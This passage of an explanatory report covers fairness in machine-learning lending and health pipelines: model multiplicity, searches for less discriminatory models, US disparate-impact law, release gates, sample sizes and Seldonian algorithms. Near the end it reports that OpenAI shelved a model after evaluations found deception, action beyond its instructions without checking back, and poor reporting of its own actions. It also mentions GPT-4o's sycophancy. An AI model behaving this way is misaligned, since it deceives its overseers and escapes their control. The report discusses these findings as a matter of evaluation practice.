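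Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FairAgent*, report more encouraging results with language models that are just as old. Their system uses a language model to analyse the data and suggest sensitive characteristics, fairness measures and methods, which the user can change. It then trains a model with an established fairness method and tunes it towards the chosen limit. In tests with five language models on Adult and on law school records, with a limit of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01, all 40 reported gaps were below 0.06. Accuracy was about 82% to 85% on Adult and about 90% on the law school data, apart from one result of 72.5%.

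Without the tolerance, 23 of the 40 gaps would have failed the limit because they were above 0.05. Dai and colleagues give a single figure for each combination, so it is unclear how much the results would vary from run to run. The two studies are hard to compare because one used tables of data and the other used images. Even so, a plausible reason for FairAgent's success is that its software measures the gap and tunes the model until the gap is close to the limit. Richter and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what fairness required and whether to check for it.

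Newer studies have tested the code that language models write, but not full agents that run and revise a pipeline. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, to write pipelines for tasks such as credit scoring and predicting reoffending. The pipelines used sensitive characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs about 88% of the time. The models could separate useful features from useless ones. Llama 3.3, for example, included 89% of the sensitive characteristics but only 11% of irrelevant features such as a person's favourite colour. Telling the models to avoid sensitive characteristics did not solve the problem.

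Bui and colleagues treat these inputs as a risk of discrimination rather than proof of it, because sensitive characteristics can sometimes help to correct bias. But none of the pipelines in the sample they checked by hand used the characteristics for that purpose.

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested four language models on 343 programming tasks and found that asking a model to reason step by step, or to act as someone who cares about fairness, increased the bias in its code. Dividing the work among several agents reduced bias when the early agents correctly defined which information the code should and should not use.

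## Choosing among equally accurate models

A lender can sometimes reduce a gap between groups without a fairness constraint or a new training method. Training the same algorithm again with a small change may produce a model that is just as accurate but makes its mistakes about different people, a phenomenon called model multiplicity. The lender can then choose the model with the smaller gap, but a pipeline that ranks models only by accuracy leaves that choice to chance.

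### The same number of errors, different people

Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply for loans, and 30 of each would repay. Two models both refuse everyone who would default, but each also refuses 10 people who would repay. The two sets of 10 do not overlap.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women who would repay, and the model refuses | 8 | 5 |
| Men who would repay, and the model refuses | 2 | 5 |
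| Women the model approves | 22 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Men the model approves | 28 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The demographic parity gap is 12 percentage points for Model 1 and zero for Model 2. Twenty of the 100 applicants would get a different answer if the lender switched models.

An AutoML tool that returns one model has to choose between equally accurate ones. On a larger validation set, the two models might score 0.901 and 0.900, and the tool would pick the first, even though the difference could easily be due to chance. The result can also depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices during training, such as the order in which it reads the records. Changing the seed could then shift three wrongful refusals from women to men, without anyone at the lender deciding to do so and without any sign of it in the accuracy score.

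Such ties are common because many applicants are hard to call. Consider someone with a 45% chance of repaying. Refusing this person is right 55% of the time and approving is right 45% of the time, so reversing the decision costs only a tenth of an expected error. In general, if $p$ is the chance of repaying, reversing the more accurate decision costs

$$|2p - 1|$$

expected errors. Among 1,000 applicants, giving up half a percentage point of accuracy allows five more errors, which is enough to reverse 50 decisions like this one. If all 50 were refusals in a group of 200, the group's approval rate would rise by 25 points.

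In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) used this calculation to find the fairest set of decisions within a given loss of accuracy. On German credit records and a set of health records, they could close the demographic parity gap completely while losing less than half a point of accuracy. On the Adult census data, closing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from those within the same accuracy loss were much less fair than the fairest one.

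These results are an upper limit on what a lender could achieve, because the researchers counted every possible combination of approvals and refusals as a model, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce. Some of the reversed decisions may also be new refusals in the better-off group, so levelling down remains a risk.

### How many decisions depend on the choice

In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues used the term underspecification for cases where the data, algorithm and metric do not determine which of many equally good models a pipeline will produce. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) conclude from this, in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, that developers have little reason to expect a model to have a property such as fairness unless they define it and optimise for it.

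Later studies measured how much the choice of model matters to individuals. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates. Two of these models, picked at random, agreed on about 91% of the people released in 2019. But for about 30% of those people, at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the rest.

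Earlier studies often found more disagreement on benchmark data. Singh and Castillo suggest that there was less in their study because their models had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation. The disagreements mostly concerned people close to the cut-off, even though the models gave very different weights to the same facts.

Minority groups may be more exposed to this arbitrariness. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions near the cut-off varied most between models, and the variation disproportionately affected people from minority groups. A lender can estimate how many of its own decisions are affected without training a huge number of models. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small but varied set of models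 gave nearly the same estimate as a set of about two million.

When models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score that any of them gives. In their test, this policy wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for ordinary scoring models of the same type, but it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17%. A lender could similarly approve anyone whom at least one good model would approve, but more borrowers would default.

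### How to search

A lender can instead look for the model with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough. In US law, a less discriminatory alternative is another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity between groups. A basic search for one among models has five steps:

1. Before training, decide how much accuracy the business can give up, such as one percentage point below the best model.
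2. Train many variants by changing the random seed, the sample of training records, the input features, the settings or the type of algorithm.
3. Discard the variants that fall outside the tolerance, and measure the gap for each of the others on records that it did not train on.
4. Choose the variant with the smallest gap, after checking each group's rates for levelling down.
5. Measure the chosen model's accuracy and gap again on fresh data.

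The last step matters because, as in a constrained search, the smallest of many measured gaps is partly due to luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of ten points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of two points. The smallest measured gap would typically be about five points, but the chosen model's gap would be around ten on fresh data.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a simple version of this search that had no accuracy tolerance in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They retrained a model 100 times, chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, and then measured it on another set. The table compares the chosen model with the average of all 100 on the Adult data. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

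| Model and what changed | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | How often the search found the model with the smallest gap on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new training samples | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, new training samples | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, new training samples | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |

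The gap fell reliably in all four searches, but usually by less than two points. With random forests, which average many decision trees, utility also improved. On the German credit data, the search did not reliably reduce the gap, partly because the dataset is small and the gap was already tiny. Dai and colleagues had estimated that random sampling could reduce the German gap by 46%, but unlike Laufer and colleagues, they did not measure the reduction on separate outcomes.

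Searching for a less discriminatory model does not have to take long. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained models on credit, employment and mortgage data and found that after about 60 models, each additional one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent.

### The argument for a legal duty to search

If a fairer model is often available at little cost, the law could require companies to look for it. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, make this argument about the US doctrine of disparate impact. A case has three steps:

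1. The person suing (the plaintiff) shows that a practice affects a protected group disproportionately.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

Black and colleagues argue that a company should have to show at the second step that it made a reasonable search. They reason that a model with a large disparity can hardly be necessary if the company could, with reasonable effort, find an equally accurate model with a smaller one. Multiplicity implies that such a model almost always exists. The company also has the data and already trains many variants to improve accuracy, so comparing their disparities adds little work. A plaintiff usually has neither the data nor the means to train alternatives.

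Their proposal has some support in older cases. After the Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, several lower courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court described finding an alternative as something the plaintiff could do. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, but defined alternatives according to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove v. Atonio* made such cases harder to win. Black and colleagues point out that the law was unclear even then. Courts and regulators have since disagreed about whether an alternative must be equally effective and how much it may cost.

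In one real case, the lending company Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than White applicants, so it tried different combinations of input features and different settings. It allowed performance to vary by as much as the uncertainty in Upstart's own performance measure, reasoning that the company already accepted that much variation. It found several alternatives with smaller disparities. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternative would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The work took most of two years, and Upstart had replaced the original model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

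The case supports the claim that a limited search can find fairer models, although Black and colleagues do not say how much the disparities fell. It also shows that the outcome can depend on how much accuracy a company is willing to lose, because a company that accepts no loss can reject almost any alternative.

### Proved limits on the search

Laufer and colleagues examine the limits of this argument. Their first result concerns models that look better only on the data at hand. Suppose a plaintiff proposes a rule that approves everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, refuses everyone in them who defaulted, and approves every recent applicant. As long as no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap in approval rates between groups of recent applicants. It beats the lender's model on both measures but is useless for deciding on future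 applicants.

A court would reject that rule, but a very flexible model can memorise its training data in a similar way. The usual remedy is to test on fresh data, but in a lawsuit both sides may already have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate in future and to have a significantly smaller disparity. The court would have to consider the model's complexity as well as its measured results.

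Suppose a lender has two models that look equally fair and picks one arbitrarily. A year of new applications then suggests that the other would have had a smaller fairness gap. The lender now has a good reason to switch, but the new data is poor evidence that it did wrong, because it could not have known this when it chose. Laufer and colleagues recommend judging past conduct on the data available before release, while later data can help to choose the next model.

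Their second result limits a common defence, that a gap is the unavoidable price of accuracy. They prove that, if some decisions may be random, a set of decisions with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the current model's utility is no higher than

$$U^* = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_1}{n_+},\; \frac{\lambda\, n_2}{n_-}\right)(b_1 - b_2)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the shares of each group who repay, with $b_1 > b_2$. The total numbers who repay and default are $n_+$ and $n_-$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on false positives.

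The lender's first validation block had 800 people in group A, of whom 75% repaid, and 200 in group B, of whom 50% repaid. With $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is $1 - (200/300) \times 0.25$, or about 0.83. A perfect predictor could close the 25-point gap by also approving 50 of group B's defaulters, which would raise the false positive rate by 50/300. The lender's first model had a utility of 0.60, so its accuracy did not require the gap. But these alternative decisions depend on knowing who will repay, and the theorem does not provide a way to find a model that makes them.

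The third result, proved by Laufer and colleagues, is that deciding whether a better alternative exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This is a weaker excuse for not searching than it sounds, because they also give an efficient method that gets as close as desired to the smallest possible gap if the lender has full information about the population. Dai and colleagues can find the exact answer quickly for demographic parity between two groups in a fixed list of people. A plaintiff therefore needs to find a much fairer model, not just a slightly fairer one, to cast real doubt on the company's search.

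The two groups of researchers differ most over models that a company tested and rejected. Black and colleagues say that such a model could be evidence that the company knew of a fairer option. But in Laufer and colleagues' experiments, a search done in good faith often did not select the model that later had the smallest gap. A company could protect itself by recording each model's results when it chooses, but rejecting a model that already looked fairer and accurate enough would be much harder to defend.

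### What lenders do in practice

US lenders were searching for alternative models well before this debate, though often by crude methods. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most of those who described a search said their firms removed one input feature at a time and retrained the model. A few firms trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

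Disputes about the tolerance were common. One interviewee described modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, was meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refused to accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Fair lending teams advised, but business executives made the final decision.

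Many firms also kept demographic data away from the people who built the models, because US law bans disparate treatment, which includes basing a lending decision on race. In some firms the modellers could not see the results of the disparity tests, so they learned only that the model had to change and had to guess how. One lender gave its modellers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could use it, to stop them from working around the ban through repeated tests.

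Samad and colleagues propose a less demanding first step: comparing different types of algorithm before tuning any of them. They call their approach relational because it compares each model with the other available models and the lender's goals, rather than with a fixed standard of fairness. The lender defines its goals in practical terms, trains several types of model, looks for features that stand in for race, and plots the results so that people can choose a model. The researchers tested five types on US mortgage applications from 2021. The gap in false positive rates between Black and White applicants ranged from 4 percentage points for a method that compares each applicant with similar past ones to 43 for a random forest.

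These five models were not equally accurate, so the comparison shows a trade-off as well as multiplicity. The random forest was the most accurate. Without race as an input, it had the highest projected loan value but refused more Black applicants than the other types. The data did not include repayment, so the researchers assumed that every approved loan was repaid and that every refused applicant would have defaulted. "Accuracy" therefore meant agreement with lenders' past decisions, including any discrimination in them. The study makes a reasonable case for comparing types of algorithm early, but it is weak evidence about which type is fairest.

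Samad and colleagues also report that an earlier mortgage project, which changed how the models were trained, reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures come from an organisation that developed the method.

### US law since April 2025

Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate the disparate impact doctrine from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the consumer law group NCLC. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect on a decision depends on which law covers that decision.

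The largest change is in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) through Regulation B, which had referred to an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, since 1977. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, effective 21 July 2026, that removed the test and declared that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

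Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* quotes the CFPB's reasoning that ECOA lacks the wording about effects found in other discrimination statutes. Black, Bogen and colleagues note that courts have consistently read ECOA as allowing disparate impact claims, and that the rule does not settle what the statute means. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, also considers it unclear whether courts will accept the new reading.

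Even if courts reject the CFPB's view, lenders now have less reason to search. Interviewees in *The Fair Lending Model* said that regular examinations by regulators drove their work on discrimination much more than the risk of lawsuits did. The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in examinations and enforcement before the rule took effect, according to its spring 2026 report to Congress, described in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

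Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under that law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the new rule will matter most for credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some business loans. State laws that recognise disparate impact still apply to those products, and the article highlights New Jersey's.

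In employment, the doctrine has been in the statute since 1991, and only Congress or the courts can change that. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, employers should also make a reasonable search for alternatives when they justify a selection test. If the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rescinds the guidelines as planned, employers will no longer have an explicit federal instruction to search, but applicants can still sue over an alternative that an employer refused to adopt.

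## Testing a candidate and deciding whether to release it

After finding a candidate by any method, a lender must decide whether to release it. The promotion rule compares the candidate's score with the current model's. A release gate is a separate check that the candidate must pass whatever its score, such as a limit on the gap between groups. A candidate can pass this check by luck, particularly if one group is small or the pipeline retries after each failure.

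### How a release gate works

A gate is usually a short script in the release workflow. It reads the candidate's test results, compares them with limits in a policy file, and stops the release if any check fails. The lender's file might require:

- accuracy of at least 82%, and no more than half a point below the current model's
- a true positive rate of at least 85% in every group
- an approval gap of at most five points
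- a record of the training data and the name of the person responsible for the model

The fixed minimum for accuracy matters because a gate that compares each candidate only with the last model could let accuracy fall by five points over ten releases.

The script must also handle missing results. Suppose a software update empties the ethnicity column, so the fairness library cannot calculate a gap and returns "not a number" (NaN). In Python and most other languages, checking whether NaN is above or below a threshold returns false. The rule "block if the gap is above 0.05" therefore lets the candidate through, while "release only if the gap is 0.05 or less" blocks it. Engineers call the first rule fail-open and the second fail-closed.

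Nirujan and colleagues review several fail-closed designs. One, by Butt and colleagues, checks the evidence at each stage from data preparation to operation and keeps signed records of the results. Another, by Nweke and Yeng, links each legal duty to a technical check and blocks the model if the evidence for that check is missing or unverifiable. A third, by Eraganeni, requires fairness tests and a person's approval for high-risk models and applies lighter checks to low-risk ones.

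Blocking a release also has a downside, because the current model stays in service. If the current model's gap is 0.12 and the candidate's is 0.06, a limit of 0.05 blocks the candidate and leaves the less fair model in use. The lender should therefore run the same tests on the current model and let a named person approve exceptions, with written reasons.

Few teams seem ready to write such gates. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, studied 204 open-source projects that used fairness libraries and 4,212 posts about problems with those libraries. Developers struggled to work out what fairness meant in a particular context and to check results after applying a correction, and a gate would automatically enforce any mistakes they made. Nirujan and colleagues add that developers adopt light tools for tracking experiments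 much more readily than tools for checking models after release, which often require them to rebuild the pipeline. Their review's findings are approximate because its two screeners often disagreed about which studies to include.

### A pipeline with a limit of 0.05

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, built a gate into a pipeline that predicts heart disease. The gate blocks a model if the demographic parity gap or the equalised odds gap between men and women is above 0.05 on validation data. After release, the pipeline retrains the model if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic for a feature, such as blood pressure, rises above 0.20. This statistic is the largest difference between the old and new data in the share of people at or below any one value.

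The researchers developed the pipeline on 303 patient records from Cleveland and later applied it to 70,000 records from another source. Their methods included XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. On the Cleveland data, the first model failed the gate. They then reweighted the training records to balance the sexes, and the new model passed.

| XGBoost model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
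|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland, before reweighting | 88% | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Cleveland, after reweighting | 86% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 70,000 records, no correction | 73.5% | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The fairness check took 41 seconds, so computing time is no obstacle to a gate like this. However, the Cleveland result is weak evidence that the gate works, because validation used only 20% of the records, or about 61 patients. Even if half of them were women, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 0.13, so a measured gap of 0.04 is compatible with a true gap of 0.25. The result from the larger dataset is much more convincing, because it has about 14,000 validation patients and a standard error of roughly 0.01.

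The Cleveland figures also do not fit together. If a model has the same true and false positive rates for men and women, then

$$\text{demographic parity gap} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{difference in disease rates}$$

A demographic parity gap of 0.31 with an equalised odds gap of zero therefore means that the recorded disease rates of men and women differ by at least 31 percentage points. After reweighting, an equalised odds gap of 0.03 can change the demographic parity gap by at most 0.03. For the demographic parity gap to be as low as 0.04, the true positive rate would have to be less than 30 points above the false positive rate for each sex. A model with rates that close could not be 86% accurate on the Cleveland data, where nearly half the patients have the disease.

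Hossain and colleagues say they ran their first audit before training, when they had only the diagnoses to compare. The original gap of 0.31 may therefore be a difference in the diagnoses rather than a bias in any model. If so, a model that diagnosed every patient correctly would also have a gap of 0.31, and the gate would block it.

The tests after release leave more questions open. The paper's summary puts the gap in production at 0.05 or less, but its results section gives 0.07. That gap triggered no alert, possibly because the researchers had used a looser limit of 0.10 in an earlier audit. Their drift test was a 30-day simulation in which the KS statistic never crossed 0.20, so it did not show whether retraining would have helped. They also tested fairness only between men and women.

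If a single drift threshold is used for all patients, a change in a small group may not trigger the alarm. If a group makes up 10% of patients and its blood pressure readings change completely, the KS statistic for all patients can rise by at most 0.10, well below the threshold. Calculating the statistic separately for each group would reveal the change.

A model can pass a fairness gate and still not be useful. On the larger dataset, Hossain and colleagues calculated net benefit, which counts correctly flagged patients and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. At a risk threshold of 15%, their model's net benefit was 0.412, barely above the 0.411 from treating everyone.

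### How many people a test needs

A measured gap is an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on the smaller group. If $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the approval rates in two groups of $n_a$ and $n_b$ people, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r_a(1-r_a)}{n_a} + \frac{r_b(1-r_b)}{n_b}}$$

With approval rates near 30%, 5,000 people in the large group and 200 in the small one, the standard error is about 0.033. Suppose the measured gap is 0.03. A gate that compares this number with a limit of 0.05 releases the model. But the one-sided 95% upper bound is

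$$0.03 + 1.645 \times 0.033 \approx 0.084$$

If the lender calculated a bound this way for many separate tests, the true gap would exceed the bound in about 5% of them. Under a stricter gate, the lender would release a model only if the upper bound was within the limit. With 200 people in the small group, no model could pass this gate, because even a measured gap of zero would have an upper bound of 0.054, which is over the limit.

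The table shows how the bound falls as the small group grows, with the measured gap still at 0.03 and the large group at 5,000:

| People in the small group | Standard error | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
| 500 | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.056 |
| 2,000 | 0.012 | 0.050 |

Certifying that a candidate meets the limit therefore takes about 2,000 people in the small group. Adding people to the large group hardly helps. With 200 in the small group, doubling the large group to 10,000 would leave the standard error at about 0.033.

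Even 2,000 may not be enough. If the true gap is 0.03, the measured gap will be higher about half the time, and the model will then fail. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take about 6,500 people in each group. An equalised odds gap needs even more applicants, because each of its two rates is calculated from only some of them. If the limit applies whichever group is favoured, the lender also needs a second bound in the opposite direction.

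With 200 people in the small group, the simple gate would block a model with no true gap about 13% of the time and release one with a true gap of 0.10 about 6.5% of the time. The strict gate would block both models, along with any candidate that improved the small group's results. A lender with little data could combine several months of applications before testing. If it can't wait, a person should compare the whole range of plausible gaps with the current model's range, rather than rely on a pass or a fail.

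### Testing many candidates on the same data

These error rates apply to one test of one candidate. Suppose a pipeline tests 20 candidates that all have a true gap of 0.10, twice the limit. If the test errors were independent, the simple gate would pass at least one of them 74% of the time. Candidates tested on the same people tend to have similar errors, which lowers this figure, but each additional candidate still raises the chance that one over the limit will pass.

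Hossain and colleagues' pipeline starts retraining when a candidate fails. If such a pipeline keeps testing on the same validation data, it may eventually release a model that passed by chance. This can happen even with the strict gate. A candidate whose true gap is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, and with 20 independent candidates like it, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

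One remedy is to divide the 5% risk equally among the tests. With 20 candidates, each test would get a risk of 0.25%, and the multiplier in the upper bound would rise from 1.645 to 2.81. The lender would then need about three times as many people in both groups to keep the same margin of error. Testing only the chosen candidate, on separate records, usually requires fewer people, as it does after a constrained search.

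Those records are no longer fresh once the lender has used them to reject a model and change the next one. A pipeline that retrains every week would need 52 new test sets a year. If 200 people from the small group apply each month, collecting 2,000 of their records for a single test takes ten months. The lender then has to retrain less often, accept a weaker test or rely more on monitoring after release.

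### Seldonian algorithms

A Seldonian algorithm makes this single final test part of the learning method. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, introduced the idea and named it after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user provides a measure of harm, $g$, which is above zero when a model's behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated risk, $\delta$. The algorithm must satisfy

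$$P\left(g(a(D)) \leq 0\right) \geq 1 - \delta$$

where $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is whatever the algorithm $a$ returns after training on it. For the lender, $g$ could be the approval gap minus 0.05, and $\delta$ could be 5%. The algorithm works in four steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts at random.
2. It uses the first part to select a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test in step 3.
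3. It runs a safety test on the second part by calculating an upper bound on $g$ for that candidate.
4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

The second step needs care because the algorithm measures many models on the same data. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) describes a later Seldonian method that doubles the margin of error during selection. If the ordinary margin is two points, the doubled margin is four. A model with a measured gap of three points would then have an upper bound of seven, above the limit of five, and the algorithm would not select it. A slightly less accurate model with a gap of one point would have an upper bound of five, which is within the limit.

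If the candidate fails the safety test, the method does not try another on the same data, since that would bring back the problem of repeated testing. "No solution found" means the data did not provide enough evidence for this candidate. A fair model may still exist, and more data might be enough to certify one.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records from 43,303 students in Brazil. The first task was to predict students' average university grades from nine entrance exams. On average, three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence.

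In the second task, the algorithms predicted whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. The researchers repeated this 250 times with different amounts of data. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions, and with enough data they lost little accuracy. Two other fairness methods, Fairlearn (which used the reductions method) and Fairness Constraints, each broke the limit under at least one definition. The comparison partly reflects different aims, because these two methods always returned a model, while the Seldonian algorithms could return none when they had too little data.

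A third experiment tested algorithms that adjust the insulin dose before meals, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The standard algorithm was penalised for low blood sugar, yet it often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The researchers present all three experiments as proofs of principle, and no patient used the treatments.

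### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only the harm that the user defines. If $g$ measures the approval gap, the algorithm does not protect against loans that leave people in debt. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not deal with undesirable behaviour the user never considered. If the measure uses labels, as equalised odds does, any bias in those labels also carries over into the guarantee.

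Calculating the upper bound with Student's t-test, or with the 1.645 in the lender's bound, also requires assuming that averages follow a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation but needs more data. With 2,000 people in the small group and 5,000 in the large one, a measured gap of 0.03 has an upper bound of 0.050 under the normal approximation and 0.062 under Hoeffding's inequality, so the lender's model would pass only if the test used the normal approximation.

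The 5% caps the share of all runs, including those that return nothing, in which the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit. The share of released models that break the limit can be much higher. Suppose that in 90 of 100 runs the candidate's true gap is just above the limit, and 5% of these candidates pass the test, giving an average of 4.5 bad releases. If the other ten candidates meet the limit and eight of them pass, more than a third of the released models would break it.

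Finally, the standard guarantee assumes that each record is drawn independently from the population the lender will use the model on. Records of approved borrowers fail this condition because they do not represent all applicants. A model can also become unfair when the lender uses it in a new place. Suppose it approves 40% of people under 40 and 20% of older people. In a city where half the men and half the women are under 40, it approves 30% of both men and women. In another city, 80% of the men and 50% of the women are under 40, so it approves 36% of men and 30% of women. The gap rises from zero to six percentage points, even though the model has not changed.

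Researchers have extended the method to such cases. Seldonian ML, the project's website, describes classifiers that use data from one city and remain fair in another with different demographics, as well as versions for conditions that change over time. These extensions still need information or assumptions about the change. In the example, knowing the second city's age profile would be enough to predict the gap only if people of the same age were otherwise similar in both cities.

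### Monitoring fairness after release

The lender can measure approval rates as soon as applications arrive, but a monthly figure is noisy. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a month, 200 of them from group B, and approves about 30% in each group. If the true gap in approval rates is 0.03, an alert set at 0.05 would still go off in about 30% of months. Nirujan and colleagues cite research by Leest and colleagues in which some teams received so many unhelpful alerts that they ignored their monitoring or turned it off.

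Combining several months of data reduces false alarms, but real problems take longer to find. An alert is also more useful if it helps staff find the cause, for example by showing which group's approval rate moved, which features changed at the same time, and whether the change began on the day of a software update.

Error rates take much longer to measure, and the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay. Some would default, though, which could harm them as well as the lender. In medicine, Nirujan and colleagues note that ethical and legal rules can prevent hospitals from withholding treatment to check a prediction.

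A substitute label may arrive sooner. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI programme uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, then compares them with the predictions of imaging software. Staff examine the cases where the two disagree. Nirujan and colleagues warn that the substitute labels can also be wrong. If they are wrong more often for one group, they could hide a real gap between groups or create a false one, so people need to check a sample from each group.

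### What people still have to review

Some harms have no metric at the time of release. A reviewer can look for them by reading a sample of cases where the candidate and the current model disagree, especially those that the current model approves and the candidate refuses. For the loan model, the reviewer might find that many of the newly refused applicants do seasonal work. The reviewer should also check for levelling down.

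A lender can learn from complaints about problems it did not think to measure. Nirujan and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which user reports helped developers find patterns of failure they had missed. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of fairness. A refused applicant may not know that a model made the decision or that similar people got loans, and people with little time or money may be less likely to complain. The lender can record each complainant's group and type of problem, then write tests for problems that recur.

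A review process that used a language model as the reviewer would still need people. Nirujan and colleagues describe a study by Bena and colleagues in which a model in this role changed its verdict when researchers only rearranged the examples in its instructions. The company that supplies the model may also update it, so an unchanged candidate could fail one month and pass the next.

If a pipeline retrains too often for people to review every release, the lender could require a review only when a candidate changes many decisions, comes close to a limit, uses new data or enters a new market. Nirujan and colleagues favour this selective oversight, but found little agreement on which cases need human review, who should do it or how to settle disagreements.

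Someone must also have the authority to stop a launch. Nirujan and colleagues found that responsibility for a failure may be spread across data engineers, developers, outside suppliers and governance staff, and that few studies explain how to assign it. Business executives usually have the final say in US lending, so a lender could also require its fair lending team's approval to prevent the people responsible for sales from overruling a failed fairness test on their own.

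On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI had described Astra as leading in areas such as software engineering and science. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Astra did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, which tested how well it stayed within its authorised tasks and how well it reported what it had done.

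These tests measured the model's behaviour rather than its ability, and OpenAI gave up a planned product because of the results. OpenAI may have found it easier to stop Astra because it had an earlier model to compare with and specific tests, which it had lacked for sycophancy in the GPT-4o case. The decision was still voluntary, since OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and judged the result itself.

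## Choosing between models on live traffic

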